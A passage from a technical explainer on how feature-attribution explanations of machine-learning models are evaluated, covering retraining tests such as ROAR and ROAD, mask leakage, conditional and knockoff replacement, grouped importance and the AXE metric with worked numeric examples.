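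Their own check on artificial data illustrates this. They fitted a linear model to 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they counted as a failure of the ordinary test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features. But all 16 features also shared a common source of noise, and a least-squares model generally gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because they help it subtract that noise from the other four. The original model did use the uninformative features. Retraining correctly showed that a model could manage without them, but not that the original model ignored them.

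For the same reason, SHAP's better result in Gajewski and colleagues' retraining test is evidence about which features help predict wine quality or house prices, and only indirect evidence about their tree models.

### The pattern of missing pixels can give away the class

Retraining also introduces its own error. Suppose a classifier predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the evaluator paints over the object in every picture and retrains the classifier. The new classifier can learn to predict "left" from a blank patch on the left, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

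*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained model extra cues. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured how much these cues reveal. They trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A mask records which pixels the explanation selected, but not their colours. For one explainer, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

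They describe the problem with an identity from information theory. Let I(A; B) be the amount that knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. Then:

I(altered image; class) = I(altered image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | altered image)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the retrained model can infer the mask from the altered image. Painting every removed pixel the same colour makes that easy. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to detect the painted pixels, and it made almost no mistakes.

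Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to spot by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the evaluator solves the averaging equations for all of them together. The evaluator then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

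Rong and colleagues tested ROAD by ranking eight explainers twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, and 0.61 when they used ROAD's filling. For example, with the fixed colour, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related explainers in one order and the best in the other, but with ROAD's filling it was the best in both.

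With the new filling, retraining also changed the rankings of explainers much less. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to score one explainer from 3,903 seconds to 33 and lets the evaluator test the original model.

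Two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. Rong and colleagues add that complete agreement might not even be desirable, since an explainer may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. ROAD's filling also restores any information about the missing pixels that can be inferred from their neighbours. This makes the altered pictures look natural, but it also prevents ROAD from measuring the importance of information that neighbouring pixels share.

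### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the score also depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. They removed pixels at random from photographs of birds, either scattered over the picture or in one solid rectangle, and then retrained the model. With 90% of the picture gone, accuracy was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for the rectangle. Neither method uses any knowledge of the model, yet the rectangle scores far better because it lowers accuracy more.

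This casts doubt on the 2018 comparison with random rankings. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other explainers removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Some of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had over the random ranking, which removed scattered pixels, may come from the shape of what they removed.

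Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of various explainers without using the images or the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* similarly reports that smoothing one explainer's heatmaps brought its ROAR score level with those of two explainers with smoother heatmaps.

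They argue that a better score after blurring doesn't show that the heatmap is more informative, because processing a heatmap can't add information about the model (the data processing inequality). This is correct, but it doesn't show that blurring made the explanations worse. Averaging several noisy thermometer readings adds no information either, and the average is still closer to the true temperature. Blurring may sometimes improve a ranking in the same way. The rectangle experiment is stronger evidence, because there was no information to recover.

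### Counting the models

Retraining takes a lot of compute, even with ROAR's shortcut of putting all the altered images into one dataset. The 2018 study created 540 altered datasets and trained five classifiers on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Half of the datasets were for a reverse test that kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight explainers at five levels of removal with three runs each, for a total of 120 runs, and left out ImageNet because of the compute required.

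The shortcut also lets the mask reveal the class, because each image in the dataset has its own pattern of gaps. With tabular data, the evaluator could avoid this by training a separate model for each set of removed columns. Every row would then lose the same columns, so the gaps could not indicate its class.

Explanations of individual predictions rank the features differently for each input, so the evaluator needs a separate model for every set of features that might be removed. The wine data that Gajewski and colleagues used has 11 features. There are 11 ways to remove one, 55 to remove two and 165 to remove three, which makes 231 models. The HELOC credit data has 23 features, so removing up to three takes 2,047 models, and covering sets of every size would take more than 8 million. But the same models can score any number of explainers, whereas ROAR needs new ones for each.

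### One model for every set of gaps

A single model can replace all 231 if it learns to make predictions whichever features are missing. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a model, called EVAL-X. Training hides each feature of each input with a 50% chance, regardless of the feature's value. With enough data and a flexible enough model, EVAL-X learns the probability of each class given any set of visible features. To test an explanation, the evaluator shows EVAL-X only the features that the explanation selects and checks how well EVAL-X predicts the label.

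Because the gaps are random during training, EVAL-X can't learn to associate their positions with a class. Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, a method that trains one network to select pixels and a second to classify the image from the selected pixels. On handwritten digits, L2X was 96% accurate with a single pixel. The value of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, so the first network was encoding the digit in the position of the pixel it selected. A model retrained on these selections, as in ROAR, could learn the same encoding. EVAL-X would not, and its low accuracy would show that the pixel itself reveals little about the digit.

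EVAL-X is still a different model from the one being explained. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that its results may therefore not reflect how the original model works. They propose training the original model itself on inputs with gaps. Each training batch contains every text twice, once in full and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. Unlike ROAR, the method can score a single explanation.

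Hase and colleagues give a different reason for doing this from the usual one. They point out that when an evaluator alters an input to a trained model and the output changes, the alteration clearly caused the change. But the model's response to something absent from its training data depends on its random starting weights and its designers' settings. For example, suppose a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words, and the evaluator replaces the word with a placeholder. The model's output for the placeholder is the same whatever the word was, and nothing in the training data determined it. People who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

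Only developers who can retrain their model can use this solution, and it may change how the model works. DFKI notes in its catalogue that training with random masking may make explanations less faithful to cause and effect. For example, suppose the outcome equals a, and a second feature, b, has a correlation of 0.9 with a. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. With ordinary training, a linear model gives a weight of 1 to a and 0 to b. Now suppose half the training inputs are complete, and in the other half each feature has a 50% chance of being set to zero. The best linear model then gives a weight of 0.74 to a and 0.34 to b, because b helps predict the outcome when a is missing. A neural network that can recognize masked features may avoid this change on complete inputs, but the developer would have to check.

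F-Fidelity, from Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes a copy of the original model on inputs with parts removed at random, and uses the same copy to evaluate all explainers. To score an explanation, it removes a random subset of the top-ranked features, which is never a larger share of the input than was removed during fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues tested metrics by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations they considered good. A sound metric should score the less noisy versions higher. The table shows how well four metrics recovered this order in tests that remove important pixels, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is its exact reverse. Grad-CAM is an explainer that produces smooth, coarse heatmaps.

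| Dataset and explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity was the best or joint best in every row, while ROAR nearly reversed the order in one. But in three of the four rows, partial removal without fine-tuning did just as well as F-Fidelity. Much of the improvement therefore comes from removing fewer pixels at a time. On a set of film reviews, even plain removal recovered the order perfectly.

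One weakness of the test is that a metric could pass it merely by giving solid shapes better scores, because noise breaks a smooth heatmap into scattered pixels. Song and colleagues' results suggest that ROAR should favor solid shapes, yet it ranked the noisier versions of Grad-CAM higher on both datasets. Leakage may explain this, since a clean heatmap may reveal more about the class than a noisy one, but neither study tested that explanation.

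### Language models that train on gaps from the start

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that developers should decide what an explanation needs to be faithful and then build those conditions into training. For example, if an explanation depends on what happens when a token is absent, the model should learn during training how to handle missing tokens.

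Their example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. It was trained to fill in tokens that had been masked, or replaced with a placeholder, and the share of masked tokens varied from none to all. Masking a token during evaluation therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on, so the evaluator doesn't need a second model or fine-tuning. The company reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The design also includes a layer of human-readable concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masked training on performance.

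Such training includes masked text in the model's training distribution, but it may also increase the effect of redundancy, because the model learns to recover missing tokens from the remaining ones. If a prompt gives a customer's name twice, masking one mention will probably change the output very little. The evaluator has to mask both mentions to find out whether the name affects the output.

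## Can features be replaced in a way that keeps their dependence?

An evaluator can keep the model fixed and choose replacement values that fit the rest of the input, instead of retraining the model on the altered inputs. Several methods do this, but each works only on some kinds of data. Even a perfect method would make a feature look unimportant if the other features predict it well, because its value could hardly change.

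A conditional prediction gap has the same formula as the ordinary one but a different way of making the altered input x′:

1. Take the top-k set from the explanation, as before.
2. Estimate how those k features are distributed among inputs that share this input's other values.
3. Draw new values for all k features together from that distribution.
4. Run the model, record the size of the change, and average over many draws.

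For PGU, the evaluator keeps the top-k set and draws all the other features.

Step 2 only required counting the people with large loans among the bank's 100 applicants. HELOC has 23 features, and hardly any two people have the same values for 22 of them, so the evaluator needs a statistical model of the data that can handle any of the more than 8 million possible feature sets.

### Formulas for normally distributed features

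If the features jointly follow a normal distribution, a formula gives the answer for every set. Let S be the features to replace and K the ones to keep. Given K, the features in S are again normal, with:

mean = μ(S) + Σ(S,K) Σ(K,K)⁻¹ (x(K) − μ(K))

covariance = Σ(S,S) − Σ(S,K) Σ(K,K)⁻¹ Σ(K,S)

Here μ is the vector of the features' averages and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose incomes at the bank average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, loans average $20,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the correlation is 0.6. The refused applicant's $40,000 loan is two standard deviations above average. Replacement incomes for this applicant should average $74,000, with a standard deviation of $16,000.

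The evaluator estimates the covariances once and solves a small set of equations for each feature set, which takes little computation. The main weakness is the assumption that the features are normally distributed. For someone who wants almost no loan, the same formulas give an average income of $26,000, and about 5% of the incomes drawn are negative. The formulas also can't produce yes-or-no values, and they treat two features as unrelated if their relation is a symmetric U-shaped curve, because their correlation is zero.

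*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) uses these formulas to compute conditional SHAP values and also presents two alternatives. A Gaussian copula applies the formulas to each value's rank in the data, so each feature can have any distribution. An empirical method reuses real rows and gives more weight to those whose kept features are close to the applicant's. Both relax the normal assumption, but the copula still allows only one shape of dependence, and the empirical method has too few close rows when many features are kept.

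In *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) used vine copulas, which build the joint distribution from many two-feature relations, each with its own shape. They report more accurate SHAP values than those from competing methods.

### Shuffling within subgroups

Another approach is to shuffle a feature only among similar rows. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes an early version by Strobl and colleagues, which groups rows that have the same values for all other features and shuffles within each group. With continuous features, every row may be its own group, in which case shuffling changes nothing.

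*Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) uses a decision tree to form the groups. The tree splits the data on the other features until the feature of interest has a similar distribution throughout each leaf, and the evaluator then shuffles that feature within each leaf. The groups are easy to describe, so the evaluator can report, for example, how much income matters among people who want loans above $30,000. The method needs one tree per feature, or one per set of features shuffled together.

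The method assumes that within a group the feature no longer depends on the others, which is only roughly true. The earlier normal features a and b have a correlation of 0.9, and shuffling a over the whole dataset multiplied its average squared distance from the value predicted from b by 9.5. Dividing the rows by b into equal groups and shuffling a within each group lowers that factor to 4.1 with two groups, 2.2 with four and 1.35 with ten. But ten groups for each of three kept features would make 1,000 cells, with about ten HELOC records in each. A tree uses fewer groups because it splits only where the distribution changes, but with little data it has to stop splitting early.

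### Knockoffs

Statisticians select variables using knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. A feature counts as relevant only if it predicts the outcome better than its knockoff. Knockoffs must be built so that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. The same knockoffs can therefore replace any top-k set of features while keeping the dependence between features.

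The evaluator can compute knockoffs from formulas when the features are normally distributed. For other data, the evaluator has to model the features' joint distribution, and errors in that model carry over to the knockoffs.

Knockoff copies also depend on their originals, which is a less obvious problem. For a and b, if the evaluator treats both features alike, even the least similar copies that meet the condition have a correlation of 0.8 with their originals. This does little harm when only a is replaced, since the average squared change is 0.40, compared with 0.38 for conditional replacement. But replacing both features should remove all the information they carry about the person, and knockoffs keep some of it. For the model (a + b)/2, the average gap is 0.36 with knockoffs and 1.10 when both values come from a random person. Knockoffs can therefore make a group of correlated features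 look much less important than it is.

### Generative infilling

A generative model can learn to fill in missing features. In images, it fills a hole using the surrounding picture, and in tables, it generates values for the empty columns. If it trains on random gaps, it can handle any set of missing features, including binary ones, as well as nonlinear relationships.

The generator needs enough data to learn the relations between features, and the evaluator has to train it and then run it for every draw. For a small credit model, the generator may take far more computation than the model under test.

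Generators often produce too little variety. Suppose a and b both equal 1, the model returns a, and the generator always replaces a with the best single guess, 0.9. The gap is then 0.1, although the correct conditional gap is 0.36. The filled-in values look realistic, so inspecting them wouldn't reveal the error, but comparing their spread with that of held-out real values might.

### Three proposals for restricted shuffling

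Borgonovo and colleagues proposed three ways to restrict shuffling in permutation importance. The first two could also supply new values for a prediction gap.

The first starts from an older method that predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. An applicant's new income is then the income predicted from the loan and savings, plus another applicant's error. This can still give impossible values, such as a negative income for an applicant whose predicted income is low. In an example with two features between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside that range.

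Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by working with ranks. They convert each value to the matching point on a bell curve, predict the feature from the others there, shuffle the prediction errors and convert back. For example, an applicant whose loan is at the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above average on the bell curve. With a correlation of 0.6, the predicted income is 0.6 standard deviations above average. If the shuffled error is −0.8, the new income is 0.2 standard deviations below average, which is the 42nd percentile of real incomes. They prove that the new points have the same distribution as the data if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence. This condition fails for features with only a few distinct values.

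The second proposal makes knockoffs on the same bell-curve scale. The third uses an idea from accumulated local effects plots, which divide a feature's range into narrow intervals and move each value only to the edges of its own interval.

They tested all three on the ten-feature simulation, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. The correct conditional importance of these two features is 0.033. The first two methods came close for linear regressions and neural networks but varied more for random forests. However, the simulation used a Gaussian copula, so this test shows only that the methods work when their main assumption holds.

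On the Boston house prices, a harder test, the first method cut the importance of the crime rate in the linear model from about 95 to 0.65. The two restricted scores for zoning mentioned earlier, 0.72 and 54, came from this method and the knockoffs. Both methods should estimate the same quantity if the copula assumption holds, so the 75-fold difference suggests that the assumption doesn't hold for these data or that a few extreme predictions dominate the average.

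The third proposal has two versions. One adds up squared changes across the intervals, and in the simulation both its values and its ranking were far from correct. The values are small because, with ten intervals, a feature that runs from 0 to 1 moves by only 0.1 across each interval. The other divides each change by the width of the interval to get a slope. It gave x₁ and x₂ the same scores as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as if all the features were independent. This is wrong by the conditional standard, but it agrees with the coefficients, which are all 1.

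### The price of conditioning

Suppose again that the model returns a, and that a and b have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For one applicant, both equal 1. To find the gap for a, we need the average distance between the new value and 1. If the new value is normal with standard deviation s, and its mean is a distance d from 1, this is:

gap = 2s × φ(d/s) + d × [2Φ(d/s) − 1]

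Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. Marginal replacement draws from the full distribution, so d = 1 and s = 1, and the gap is 0.484 + 0.683 = 1.17. Conditional replacement draws from the distribution given b = 1, which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √0.19, or about 0.436. So d = 0.1 and s = 0.436, and the gap is 0.339 + 0.018 = 0.36.

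The model uses only a, yet conditioning removes more than two thirds of a's gap. The table shows how this reduction changes with the correlation. The last column gives the weight at which an unrelated feature c, if added to the model and also equal to 1 for this applicant, would start to rank above a.

| Correlation of a and b | Conditional gap for a | Weight at which c overtakes a |
|---|---|---|
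| 0 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a feature with a third of *a*'s weight ranks above *a*. An explanation that correctly ranks *a* first would then get a lower conditional PGI at k = 1 than one that ranks *c* first.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that if a model uses two correlated features, both can look unimportant. A reader who sees two low scores may drop both features and lose the information they share.

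For linear models, Hooker and Mentch suggest dividing a feature's conditional importance by the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. This raises the importance of a from 0.38 to 2, the same value as for an unrelated feature with a weight of 1. The correction isn't exact for other models. At a correlation of 0.99, the divisor is also only 0.02, so a small error in the estimated variance causes a large error in the result.

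In some methods, the low scores are intended. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's importance over a whole dataset as the information about the model's output that it adds to a few closely related features, divided by the information in all of them together. Suppose a model approves exactly those of the bank's 100 applicants who have high incomes. Income then scores 0.72 and loan size scores 0. If the related features also included an exact copy of income, both income columns would score 0. Conditioning on only a few related features makes the score easier to estimate, because the evaluator doesn't have to model all the features at once. The method's clearest advantage came in simulations with near-duplicate features, and Sengupta and colleagues describe the comparisons on real data as mixed.

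### Moving correlated features as a group

If two features carry the same information, the evaluator can change them together. In the earlier example with annual income, monthly income and savings, adding separate noise to each column gave different rankings for two models that make the same predictions for real people. When both income columns get the same noise, the income group has a gap of 0.80 and savings has a gap of 0.48 in both models, so the rankings agree.

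The evaluator can replace a whole group of features by copying all its values from one other person, which keeps the relations within the group. This still breaks relations between groups, so the groups should be nearly independent of each other.

Choosing the groups takes some judgement. Sometimes the evaluator can group features by what they mean, such as the columns that encode one category or the readings from one medical test. Otherwise the evaluator can join features whose correlation exceeds a threshold, but the result depends on the threshold and on the rule for adding features to a group. For example, features a and b may have a correlation of 0.7, and so may b and c, while a and c are uncorrelated. Grouping all three joins two uncorrelated features, and any other grouping splits a correlated pair. A low threshold may put most of the dataset into one group, and the importance of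 such a large group is not very informative.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) lists three difficulties: dependence between groups, varying correlation within them, and differences in group size. It measures a group's importance both by removing the group from the full model and by adding it to a model with no features. The two results can differ greatly. In the retraining example, where the outcome was a + b + 0.5c, removing a raised the squared error by only 0.19, while adding a to a model with no features lowered it by 3.61. A large difference between the two numbers shows that other features share a's information.

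A group score can't show which feature in the group the model uses, so an engineer who needs to know which data feed to protect still has to test the features separately.

The same paper also divides a group's score among its members with Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP. This brings back the dispute over how to divide credit between correlated features. If the outcome depends only on a, and b has a correlation of 0.9 with a, b still gets about 40% of the group's score.

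Scoring an existing explanation raises a further problem, because the explanation ranks individual features and the metric now requires a ranking of groups. Adding up the attributions in each group gives different results depending on whether their signs are kept. If f = 3a − 2b and b is a copy of a, the gradients sum to 1, which is the right weight for the group, but their absolute values sum to 5. When features are only partly correlated, neither sum is exactly right.

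### Movements that a body could make

In some data, physical limits determine which changes are realistic. In *From Movements to Metrics*, Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024) studied a neural network that recognizes actions such as writing or jumping from joint positions recorded by a depth camera. They objected to masking joints because it distorts the skeleton the network learned from.

They instead moved each selected joint a fixed distance in a random direction, with the same shift in every frame so that the joint didn't jitter. They started at 2.5 cm, which is within the camera's tracking error of 1 to 7 cm. This is a sensible way to choose the size of the noise, because the network receives errors that large in normal use. They then increased the distance to as much as 80 cm.

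The table compares CAM, an explainer that highlights the joints behind a classification, with a random ranking. The scores are areas under the curve.

| Action and distance | CAM PGI | Random PGI | CAM PGU | Random PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, 2.5 cm | 2.08 | 2.19 | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Writing, 40 cm | 10.86 | 12.23 | 7.83 | 9.16 |
| Writing, 80 cm | 15.06 | 14.99 | 10.79 | 13.25 |
| Jumping, 2.5 cm | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
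| Jumping, 80 cm | 2.28 | 5.47 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

On PGI, the random ranking matched or beat CAM in every row but one, where CAM's lead was negligible. Pellano and colleagues concluded that prediction gaps may be unreliable for this network. But CAM may rank the joints badly, in which case its low PGI score is correct. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. At 2.5 cm, the network's output for jumping hardly changed, which leaves little for any metric to measure.

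The shifts also preserve the body's proportions less well than they seem to. Each joint moves independently, so the elbow and wrist can each move 2.5 cm in opposite directions and make the forearm 5 cm longer. Rotating the elbow would keep the bones the same length, but it would also move the wrist and hand, so the evaluator would again be changing a group of joints and couldn't tell how much each one mattered.

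In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2025) questioned this procedure because its results resembled those of random changes. They masked body points by setting the network's learned weights for those points close to zero, which left the input unchanged.

The main test used 557 videos of infants at risk of cerebral palsy. The network identified 94.4% of the recordings of infants with the condition. Masking the ten points that SHAP ranked as most important for that diagnosis cut this to 37.2%, while masking ten random points cut it to 61.2%. The larger drop shows that SHAP's ranking contains information about the network.

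However, masking a single random point already lowered the figure to 72.8%, almost two thirds of the drop from masking ten. The network seems to react strongly to almost any change in these weights, because it never trained with one switched off. Changing the weights avoids creating impossible skeletons, but the resulting network differs from the one that was trained.

### AXE uses only real inputs

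AXE, the metric from Rawal and colleagues that makes no altered copies, works as follows:

1. Run the model on every row of the dataset and store its predictions.
2. For the input under test, take the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
3. Find the rows that are closest to the input on those k features alone.
4. Predict the model's output for the input from the stored predictions of these neighbours.
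5. Repeat for all inputs and record how often the result matches the model's real output.

The evaluator can repeat this for every k and take the area under the curve, as with PGI. The neighbour search must exclude the input itself. Otherwise, every explanation would get a perfect score when only one neighbour is used. In tests with one, three, five and nine neighbours, the scores broadly agreed.

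On HELOC, AXE needs one model call for each of the 9,871 records, and the stored predictions can be reused for any number of explainers, whereas PGI needs 2.3 million calls for each explainer. AXE's remaining work is searching for neighbours, which gets less reliable as k grows because few people are close on many features at once.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with the model discussed earlier, which outputs 1 if the first feature is above zero and ignores the second. The data form four clusters of 5,000 points each, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). They test the input (2, 2).

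If the explanation names the first feature, the neighbours are points whose first feature is near 2. They come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, so AXE is about 1. If the explanation names the second feature, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the model outputs 1 for half the points and 0 for the rest, so AXE is about 0.5. The correct explanation has the higher AXE for any number of neighbours up to 10,000.

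PGI stays at or near zero for both explanations until the noise is wide enough to move points across the boundary, which is two units away. At that width, many of the altered points lie in the empty space between clusters.

This is a good argument against additive noise, but not against altering inputs in general. Suppose the evaluator replaces a point's first feature with the value from a random row. Half the time the point stays in the upper right cluster, and half the time it lands in the upper left one, where there are also real data. The gap is 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so marginal replacement gives the right answer with almost no unrealistic points. It works because the two features are nearly independent in this example.

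### Can AXE reward a feature that the model ignores?

It can, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Rawal and colleagues don't test this case directly, but a small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model approves an applicant if a + 0.4c is above zero, and ignores b. The correlation between a and b is 0.9, and c is unrelated to both. All three are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the AXE scores for a very large dataset and many neighbours.

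| Features the explanation names | AXE |
|---|---|
| a | 0.88 |
| b | 0.81 |
| c | 0.62 |
| a and c | 1.00 |
| a and b | 0.88 |
| b and c | 0.87 |

With one feature, AXE scores b, which the model doesn't use, higher than c, which it does. With two, the correct pair scores clearly higher than the others. But averaging over k = 1, 2 and 3 doesn't remove the problem. The ranking b, c, a scores 0.89 and c, a, b scores 0.87, although only the second puts both of the features the model uses ahead of the one it doesn't.

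AXE rewards proxies because it closely resembles a conditional PGU, which also rewards them. The neighbours match the applicant on the named features and differ on the others as real people do, so each neighbour acts as a copy of the applicant with realistic replacements for the other features.

Rawal and colleagues want explanations that help people predict the model's output, and b's score is appropriate for that purpose. But an auditor who wants to know which of two closely related columns the model uses still has to change one and leave the other alone, even if no real person has the resulting combination of values.
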